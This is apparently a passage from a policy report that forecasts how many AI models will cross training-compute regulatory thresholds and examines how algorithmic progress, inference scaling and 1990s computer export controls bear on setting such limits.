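The exponent k was between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of the compute, models in the next factor of ten use 9%, and so on. The simulation fills each of these size bands with randomly drawn models until the band's compute runs out. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times.

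A rough calculation for 2025 starts with the 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP that models in the database used in 2023. After two years of growth at 4.1 times a year, the total is 2.3 × 10^27. The largest model uses 16% of that, or 3.6 × 10^26, which is close to the 4.6 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 3. The top band gets 90% of the total, or 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP, and a typical model in it uses 1.1 × 10^26, so it contains about 18 models. The next band has a tenth of the top band's compute, but its models also use a tenth as much each, so it contains about 18 as well.

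Total compute cancels out of this calculation. With k equal to 1,

models per factor of ten in size ≈ 2.8 ÷ largest model's share of training compute

Each band has about 57 models if the largest model uses 5% of all training compute, and fewer than six if it uses 50%. The number of models above a fixed threshold therefore depends on how many bands lie between the threshold and the largest model, and on how concentrated the compute is.

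### The results to 2028

The table gives Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
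| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The medians imply about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The annual number rises by eight to ten each year because the largest training run keeps moving further above the threshold. The total number of models therefore grows at an increasing rate, but more slowly than exponentially.

Raising the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of growth in the number of models it covers. The median estimate is 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. To keep the total near 25, a regulator would have to raise the threshold by a factor of about 3.2 every year.

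Changing the growth rate has only a modest effect on the forecast. If Kumar and Manning weight the two growth rates equally, the median forecast for the 10^25 FLOP threshold at the end of 2028 rises from 165 models to 195. If they give the historical rate a weight of one tenth, the median falls from 165 to 150. Drawing the largest model's share evenly from its range, instead of favouring low values, gives a median of 137.

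The division of compute among smaller models matters much more. With k between 0.5 and 0.7, smaller models get a larger share of the compute and the median rises to 359, above the main 90% interval. Kumar and Manning tried these values because the database misses many smaller models, and they warn that their intervals don't account for this source of error.

The error will probably grow. Almost every model above 10^25 FLOP was notable when that was close to the frontier. By 2028, when a few models may exceed 10^28, a model just above 10^25 could have used a thousandth of the largest model's training compute and attract little attention. For comparison, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by mid-2025, but the database had compute estimates for only 84 notable ones. The forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 is therefore better read as a low estimate of how many will exist.

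The number of models the EU actually regulates could be higher or lower. Kumar and Manning note that the Act doesn't cover models available only outside the EU, such as in China, and that developers might avoid releasing large models where the rules are strict. But companies that modify someone else's model may also come under the rules. Kumar and Manning were unsure whether video generators such as OpenAI's Sora would count as general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, suggest that video generators usually will.

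### How much the test on past data proves

To check their method, Kumar and Manning used it to reproduce the number of models in each year from 2020 to 2023. All 24 actual counts, 12 for fixed thresholds and 12 for thresholds defined relative to the largest model, fell inside the method's 90% intervals. For 2023, for example, the database had 19 models above 10^24 FLOP, and the interval was 13 to 44.

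Kumar and Manning call this considerable evidence that the forecasts will also hold. That seems too strong, because they built the method from data that include the test years, so it should reproduce those years. The range for k came from 2017 to 2023 data, and they chose the upper limit for the largest model's share to include GPT-3.

The test was also easy in other ways. Four of the 24 counts were zeros for thresholds that no model had yet come near. Many of the others overlap, because a model above 10^25 FLOP is also above 10^24 and stays in the total in later years. The intervals are also wide, and the one for models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023 runs from 36 to 128. Finally, past data can't show whether assumptions about the future are right, such as the fall in the training share from 40% to 30%.

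The result for 2024 is better evidence, since Kumar and Manning left that year out when they fitted the method. Their median was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24. But they had set the size of the year's largest model to match GPT-4o, which removed one of the main sources of uncertainty, and the result covers only one year. A stronger test would fit the method to data up to 2021, for example, and forecast 2022 and 2023 without any later information.

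### Epoch AI's projection

Kumar and Manning derive the number of models from the compute available, while Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number directly. It first calculates the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then forecasts how many notable models developers will release each year, and places them below the largest one according to the pattern of model sizes since 2010.

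Epoch AI used three scenarios. In the table, a model is "near the frontier" if it was trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
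| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, training compute for the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. Epoch AI originally assumed more investment, but supplying enough power to train all the models looked impossible, so it cut the cost of the largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one. The aggressive scenario is still best treated as an extreme case, because even after this cut it needs about 700 GW for training in 2030, while Epoch AI expects roughly 100 GW for all AI data centres.

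For the first two years, the two forecasts of models above 10^26 FLOP are close.

| Date | Kumar and Manning, median | Epoch AI, median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 7 | 10 |
| Start of 2027 | 24 | 30 |
| Start of 2028 | 47 | 80 |

After that, Epoch AI's numbers rise faster. In its median scenario, the number of models near the frontier grows 11% a year and the total number of notable models grows 18%. Kumar and Manning's method keeps the number of models in each size band about the same. They also project slower growth in training compute in 2027, which widens the difference. The early agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both forecasts use the same database.

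Epoch AI's test on past data was harder than Kumar and Manning's because it kept later data out of the fit. Epoch AI fitted trends to data up to 2022 and forecast the number of new models in 2024, then did the same with data up to 2019. The average error across four thresholds was 5 models for the two-year forecast and 8.5 for the five-year one. However, the test covered only a simplified version of the method, which extended the trend in training compute without calculating it from investment and chips. An error of five models also matters more for a high threshold, since fewer models cross it. By Kumar and Manning's figures, only about 20 models crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2024.

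Both methods suggest that better hardware forecasts would improve these counts very little. Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar and the length of training runs had much less effect than the number of models or how compute was spread among them. The size-band calculation shows why. If chips were twice as fast as expected and the largest run doubled, the threshold would be another 0.3 orders of magnitude below that run. With about 15 models per order of magnitude, that adds only four or five models a year. But if the largest model's share of compute were half as big as expected, the number of models in every band would double.

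### Counting the models that already exist

Even the current number of models above 10^25 FLOP is uncertain. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were above the threshold. It listed another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. The true number could be as high as 55 even if the search missed nothing. This range is about two-thirds as wide as Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the end of 2025, which runs from 32 to 64.

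Of the 33 models, Epoch AI labels only nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, based on its compute figures. For most of the high-precision models, it had the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so it could calculate their training compute directly. Eight of the speculative models have no compute figure at all, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI included these eight because they performed well and their developers had enough chips.

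When a developer publishes too little information about a model, Epoch AI often estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the model's compute from its score. It takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks.

To test this method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute one at a time and estimated their compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU threshold. The list includes Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from their scores. If either estimate is too high by the average factor, that model is actually below the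 threshold.

The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer and so score higher than expected for their training compute. As more leading models work this way, outsiders will find it harder to count them. The Commission should be able to count them more accurately, since providers have to notify it, but public forecasts depend on public data.

The count also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Under the EU guidelines, a modified model can count as a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If developers keep putting more compute into post-training, more updates will exceed that threshold, and the number of models the law covers will grow faster than Epoch AI projects.

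### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A regulator could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold. In their example, the regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months. Until the next update, the rules apply to every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute.

"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" forecasts that a threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest training run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A threshold half an order of magnitude below the largest run would cover 6 to 8, and one set one and a half orders below would cover 20 to 24. Because these counts would change little from year to year, a regulator could plan for a steady workload.

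This steadiness comes mostly from the method's assumptions. In the size-band calculation, the number of models near the frontier depends only on the largest model's share of compute, and Kumar and Manning use the same range of shares for every year from 2025 to 2028, so the median was almost bound to stay flat. In any single year, their 90% intervals for a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest run go from as few as 6 models to as many as 35. The actual numbers from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, so the regulator's work would have almost tripled from 2020 to 2021.

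One developer's decision can also move the threshold a long way. Before Grok 3's release in February 2025, the largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Grok 3 would have raised it about ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. The rule would then no longer have covered a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1. Of the 25 models with compute figures on Epoch AI's list, only six are above the new threshold, including Grok 3.

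Erben and colleagues point out that such jumps would make planning harder for developers. A leading laboratory could also time its disclosures to move the threshold. To reduce these problems, they suggest using the overall trend in frontier training compute instead of the single largest run. The regulator would still need developers to report their training compute, because the public record of the largest runs since early 2025 is so incomplete.

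A more basic objection is that a model's risk may depend on what it can do, regardless of what other models exist. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it doesn't become safer when another company trains a model ten times as large. But a frontier-connected threshold would then stop covering new models the size of the first one. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature warned that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further laws.

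Erben and colleagues argue in reply that society adapts to new abilities, partly by using other AI models for defence, so an ability that was dangerous at first may become less so. A second reply is that regulators learn most from the newest models, because nobody has yet seen what they can do. The EU's own definition also supports a relative threshold, because it describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A fixed number of FLOP fits that definition less well as the most advanced models improve.

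The choice therefore depends on what the threshold is for. A frontier-connected threshold suits a regulator that wants early warning of new abilities and has a small staff. It is poor at controlling an ability that stays dangerous, because the rules would stop applying to models with that ability just as more developers became able to train them. Cheaper computing and better algorithms make this weakness more serious by putting a given ability within more developers' reach.

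### Who can change the numbers

The EU has the clearest procedure for updating its threshold. The law as of July 2026, shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

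These two reasons can conflict. More efficient hardware lets developers buy more FLOP for the same money, so more models exceed the threshold, which is a reason for the Commission to raise it. Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer FLOP, which is a reason to lower it. Under the law, the Commission decides which matters more. In July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP.

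Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the rules would cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, that threshold would cover 24 models by the end of 2026 and 47 a year later, so one increase wouldn't be enough for long. Erben and colleagues also proposed that regulators review the threshold twice a year and, because developers plan training runs months ahead, publish the range they expect for future thresholds. Training compute roughly doubles in six months, so regulators would have to set a threshold at each review that still works after another doubling.

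The Commission has other ways to change how many models it oversees. It can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if the model is capable enough, and it can accept a provider's argument that a model above that threshold poses no such risk. It can revise the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models more easily than the 10^25 threshold, since the 10^23 figure appears only in its guidelines.

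US executive agencies could have changed the compute thresholds in both Executive Order 14110 and the AI Diffusion Framework without a new law. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and its threshold of 10^26 operations applied only until the Secretary had defined them. The Bureau of Industry and Security could have amended the framework's threshold. The order was also easy for the next president to revoke, because that didn't require a new law either.

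California chose a slower procedure. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology will advise lawmakers from 2027 on how to redefine the law's scope, but the legislature must pass any change itself, according to a California Legislature analysis. An earlier bill, SB 1047, also used a compute threshold. A California State Assembly analysis describes a proposed amendment that would have let a new state office update that bill's definition of a covered model from 2027. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recounts.

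If a change to the threshold took a year to take effect, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP could almost double in the meantime, based on Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the ends of 2026 and 2027. The number of companies with the heaviest duties should grow more slowly because of the $500 million revenue limit, since few AI developers earn that much and one company can release many models.

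## How cheaper computing and better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

Cheaper chips bring more models above a threshold fixed in FLOP, while better algorithms and training data let developers build equally capable models below it. These changes happen at very different speeds, which can be compared by how much each lowers the cost of a training run.

### What 10^26 FLOP costs

Take an H100 that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, and assume that it rents for $2 an hour:

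10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69.4 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

This covers only the final run, not staff or earlier experiments. Heim and Koessler estimate that the same run would cost $70 million. They assume a rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they call optimistic, but most of the difference comes from utilisation. Their figure implies about 7 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, which is over 70% of the H100's 16-bit peak and well above what developers usually achieve.

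If rental prices fall in line with the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured, the run would cost $139 million ÷ 1.49² ≈ $63 million after two years. At the two ends of Epoch AI's interval, 36% and 66%, it would cost $75 million and $50 million. Rents don't always follow chip prices, though, and in early 2026 they rose.

A developer who only wants the capability that once took 10^26 FLOP can spend much less. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, then after two years the developer needs 10^26 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $7 million. This is a twentieth of the original price, because chip progress makes the run 2.2 times cheaper and better algorithms make it another nine times cheaper. The developer would not have to report this run under a rule with a 10^26 FLOP threshold.

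By the same arithmetic, the EU's threshold may now correspond to much more capable models than it once did. GPT-4, the first model above 10^25 FLOP, used about 2 × 10^25 and came out in March 2023. If the compute needed to match its performance falls threefold each year, a developer could do it in late 2026 with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost roughly half a million dollars at $2 an hour per chip.

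### Leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of who gains from these changes:

performance = f_a(f_h(money spent))

Here f_h gives the compute the money buys, and f_a gives the performance a model reaches with that compute. Both improve over time. Reaching a fixed level of performance therefore takes less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

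They imagine a large company, a smaller one and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large company is the first to train a model with a new capability. As efficiency improves, the smaller company becomes able to train one too, and eventually so does the individual. By then the large company has trained a more capable model, because the same improvements let it do more with its budget.

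The model also implies how long followers have to wait. If everyone has the same algorithms and chips, then

delay in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

With the rates used above, the yearly gain is a factor of 1.49 × 3 ≈ 4.5. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is 1.5 years behind, and one with a hundredth is about three years behind. In practice, leaders also raise their spending and keep their best algorithms secret, which lengthens the delay.

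Other things also shorten the leader's head start. If the leader publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them without doing any training. Rivals can also steal the parameters or learn from the model's answers. DeepSeek, which publishes its models, came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Followers also catch up if the leader reaches a point where more performance adds little practical ability.

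A compute threshold can still work fairly well for a rule aimed at the first dangerous model. That model will most likely come from one of the biggest spenders, so the regulator can watch the largest training runs and even raise the threshold as they grow. The main exception is specialised models. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, needed only about 10^20 FLOP, and similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon.

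A rule meant to cover every later model with the same capability has to lower its threshold as the compute needed for that capability falls. If the threshold started at 10^26 FLOP and fell threefold a year, it would reach 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP after four years. A training run of that size would then cost about $350,000, which many companies and universities could afford. The regulator would have to supervise all of them, including the many whose models posed no danger.

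Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large developers is effective against the worst risks for a limited time. Governments should use that time to find out what the leading models can do and prepare defences. For instance, a leading developer's model could find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one helped design.

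### How fast the compute requirement falls

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 analysis led by Anson Ho, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only improvements in pre-training. With updated data, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two to six times a year, also based on 2024 research.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about six. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then related capability to training compute:

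capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number k is the gain from more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. A comparison of models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6).

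The weak point is the estimate of k, which is based on only three families of four Llama models each. The estimate is 4 for the Llama 2 family and 20 for the Llama 3.1 family. Given the confidence intervals for all three families, k could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, draws a line through those that reached it with the least compute so far. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, while an average that gives more weight to the lines the analyst trusts most shows it falling about 60-fold. Some lines have so few points that they can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok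 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that would imply a 240-million-fold gain.

The table applies each rate to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, with chips improving 49% a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $7 million |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.7 million |
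| 16× | 3.9 × 10^23 | $240,000 |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^22 | $17,000 |

The EU's threshold would still cover the copy only at the lowest rate. The costs differ by a factor of 400, whereas Epoch AI's whole interval for chip progress changes the answer by a factor of 1.5. A better forecast of chip prices would therefore barely help a regulator predict when a capability will spread.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure is for catching up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Followers can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance using 3% of its training compute. Distillation doesn't help the leader, who has no better model to learn from. Catch-up can therefore be much faster than progress at the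 frontier, and the catch-up rate is what matters for a rule about later copies.

Benchmark scores probably exaggerate the rate of algorithmic progress, because developers tune their models to do well on them. A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought that 16- to 26-fold a year was a reasonable estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls, but an overestimate of algorithmic progress.

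There is also evidence that better algorithms help small developers less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. When the results are extrapolated to the compute scale of 2023, the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the study's efficiency gains, measured logarithmically. If gains depend on scale, a single yearly rate overstates how quickly a capability reaches people with small budgets. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude.

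Epoch AI's review gives a guess of around 10 times a year for the true rate, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. For a regulator, 3 times a year looks like a cautious low figure, since it leaves out post-training and is based on data that end in 2023. The 60-fold rate is more useful for stress testing than for planning.

### Is compute a good enough proxy for risk?

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds as governments have written them are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk, mainly because the link between compute and risk keeps changing and nobody has a good record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. No government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26.

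Hooker's main evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. Between 2022 and 2024, the best score on a public leaderboard for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it counts parameters instead of compute. Llama 3 8B easily beats BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion parameters, partly because its training used more compute. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took 7 × 10^23 FLOP, almost twice as much as BLOOM's 4 × 10^23.

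The objections about measurement are harder to answer. A model with safety training and one without it have the same FLOP count. A product may chain several models that are each below the threshold. Executive Order 14110 also had a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological data. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold without any clear sign of greater danger. A developer could also have avoided this lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

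Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds. They want to use compute only as a first filter, before anyone can test the model. A filter should also be hard to evade. If the algorithms stay the same, a developer can't use less training compute without making the model worse, but it can easily make a model do badly on a test.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a compute threshold, governments would have to make start-ups test models that almost certainly have no dangerous abilities. That seems right if the alternative is making every developer test its models, though a revenue limit would also exempt most start-ups.

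Heim and Koessler make the stronger argument about the first dangerous model. But their defence doesn't justify using a fixed threshold to control a known capability for years, and they say themselves that thresholds will very likely need updating. Their recommendation that regulators count only pre-training compute is also outdated. They based it partly on later training usually taking about 1% as much compute, and the figure for DeepSeek's R1 was already far higher.

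### Computing at the time of use

A model can also use more compute when it answers, by reasoning for longer or by trying many solutions and picking the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing this with training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × extra orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times the usual compute for each answer. Each tenfold increase in compute per answer is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude more training compute, so four such increases add 2.8. The model's training compute would still be below every threshold for risky models now in law. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to inference.

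Three things limit the problem. Many techniques stop helping after a certain amount of extra compute, although Ord notes that o3 used 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model without reaching that point. The gains are largest in tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The user also has to pay for the extra compute on every answer. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one with 10,000 times the compute costs $100. Few people would pay that for everyday questions, but someone looking for a serious software flaw might.

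Heim and Koessler suggested setting the threshold about an order of magnitude lower to allow for future improvements after pre-training. They relied on an estimate that such improvements help a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. Hooker cites the same estimate as a reason to distrust thresholds. The suggested margin covers most of that range but not the 600-fold gain in Ord's example. Heim and Koessler doubted that such improvements could let a model skip several generations.

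A regulator could count inference too, but then the same model would be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. Ord suggests covering all models above 10^26 FLOP, plus those above about 10^24 FLOP whose developers have trained them to benefit from heavy inference. Coverage would then still depend on the model rather than the user, but the boundary would be vaguer.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that using a lot of compute, for training or inference, remains a fairly reliable way to gain capability. Governments could therefore supervise large-scale computing in general, but they would have to learn what customers do with their chips, which is much more intrusive than checking for large training runs. The EU has a simpler answer when developers use inference to produce training data, because Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the compute used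 to generate synthetic data.

### Possible remedies

California's vetoed SB 1047 would at first have covered a newly trained model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. In the example above, the cost of 10^26 operations falls from $139 million to $100 million in about ten months. After that, only the cost requirement limits which models are covered, and the compute needed to meet it rises 49% a year. Such a rule automatically exempts small developers and covers fewer models than a fixed compute threshold. But it becomes less effective at controlling copies, because they get cheaper while the limit stays at $100 million.

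*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that every threshold include a mechanism for updating it, and Heim and Koessler recommend that officials review thresholds at least every couple of months. A threshold might need to fall as fast as algorithms improve, but no faster. It can fall more slowly, or even rise, if society gets better at defending itself. Hooker prefers a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released that year, combined with an index of several risk measures. With a percentile, the caseload can still grow if developers release more models.

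Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but small changes in wording can alter the results, and no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Regulators could instead multiply a run's FLOP by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, a measure that analysts call effective compute. This would correct the drift exactly if the gain were known, but two years of progress would multiply the count by 9 at the lowest rate in the table and by 3,600 at the highest, so two honest analysts could classify the same run very differently. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet.

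Tests of company size, such as the revenue threshold in California's SB 53, don't weaken as chips and algorithms improve, though they don't cover small companies that copy a dangerous model. Size could also be measured by number of users, but Heim and Koessler note that a developer can't know that number before release.

MIRI's draft international agreement of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow the limit to come down as algorithms improve. The limit is meant to stop anyone from reaching a dangerous capability, so it has to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach that capability. If better algorithms cut that compute to a third each year, the limit would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years, which 16 H100s could perform in a week. If they cut it to a sixth each year, the limit would be 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in less than four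 days.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must either monitor a growing share of the world's computing power or start with a large one. It also warns that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up algorithmic progress. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but they can't find every machine with a single chip. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, although compliance with that restriction is far harder to verify than the number of chips in a building.

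## Setting performance limits for exported chips

A chip limit applies to hardware before anyone trains a model on it. To set one, a government has to judge how soon a given speed will become common. In the 1990s, the United States used published forecasts to do this for whole computers, and officials faced many of the problems that now arise with AI chips.

### Two bounds for a computer limit

The US government used to measure computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, the Commerce Department required a licence in 1992 to export any computer faster than 195 MTOPS, and raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. Officials worried mainly about nuclear weapons design, code-breaking and advanced conventional weapons.

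The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned a study from Stanford University. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that controls make sense only if three conditions hold: an important military problem requires a fast computer, a country of concern has the skill to work on that problem, and the government can keep such computers from that country. They used these conditions to derive lower and upper bounds for the limit.

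**The lower bound** is the speed below which computers are too widespread to control. It depends on the computers' sales, size and price, whether resellers handle them, and how easily buyers can upgrade them. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a new model can no longer be controlled about two years after launch, partly because owners start replacing their machines and the maker loses track of the old ones. They put the bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They forecast that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

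**The upper bound** is the speed needed for the military uses that the government wants to prevent. Goodman and colleagues found a group of research and development uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000.

A useful limit had to lie between the two bounds. By the study's forecast, the lower bound would pass 7,000 MTOPS within about two years. If it rose steadily between the forecast figures, it would pass 10,000 in about 1998. After that, no limit could protect either group of uses. Goodman and colleagues suggested that uncontrollable computers would be fast enough for most national security uses by the end of the decade.

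### How the government used the forecast

New rules took effect in January 1996. They set no limit for close allies and a limit of 10,000 MTOPS for a second group of countries. For a third group, which included China, Russia and India, the limit was 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The rules essentially banned sales to a fourth group, which included Iran and North Korea.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a review by Congress's audit office, found that officials had used the Stanford study to set these limits. It criticised the study for giving no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. For example, the study suggested that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand, but never estimated what tracking would cost. GAO also criticised the study for not assessing what countries of concern could do with faster computers, although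 the government had asked for this. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when the study classed anything below 4,000 MTOPS as uncontrollable.

GAO's research suggested that the controls still had some effect. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated foreign markets, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar export controls, so China and Russia couldn't easily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without facing restrictions. This doesn't refute the forecast, which was mainly about American computers reaching restricted buyers through resale. Some American computers did get past the controls, including 17 that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained illegally, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine.

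The higher limits greatly reduced the number of licences. The government issued 395 for computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997.

### From 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in China, Russia and the other countries in their group. From August 2000 the same limit applied to military buyers.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
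| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months on average. But officials did not change it for three and a half years, then raised it five times in the next two and a half.

The forecast that uncontrollable computing would pass 16,000 MTOPS by the end of the decade was correct but much too cautious. Universities and laboratories had learned to link many ordinary computers into clusters, and by May 1999 clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues had given clustering little weight and recommended more study. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective because a cluster could be 2.5 times as fast as the new limit of 28,000 MTOPS without containing a single machine that needed a licence. A research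 centre in India had already built one. But officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, pointed out that running a cluster was harder than building it, because users had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer maker's software did automatically.

The last increase relied on a forecast about one product. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the Bush administration told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. The new limit, 190,000 MTOPS, was the speed of a popular server of this kind. GAO concluded that the administration had not adequately justified the change. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) had reached the same conclusion about the previous increase.

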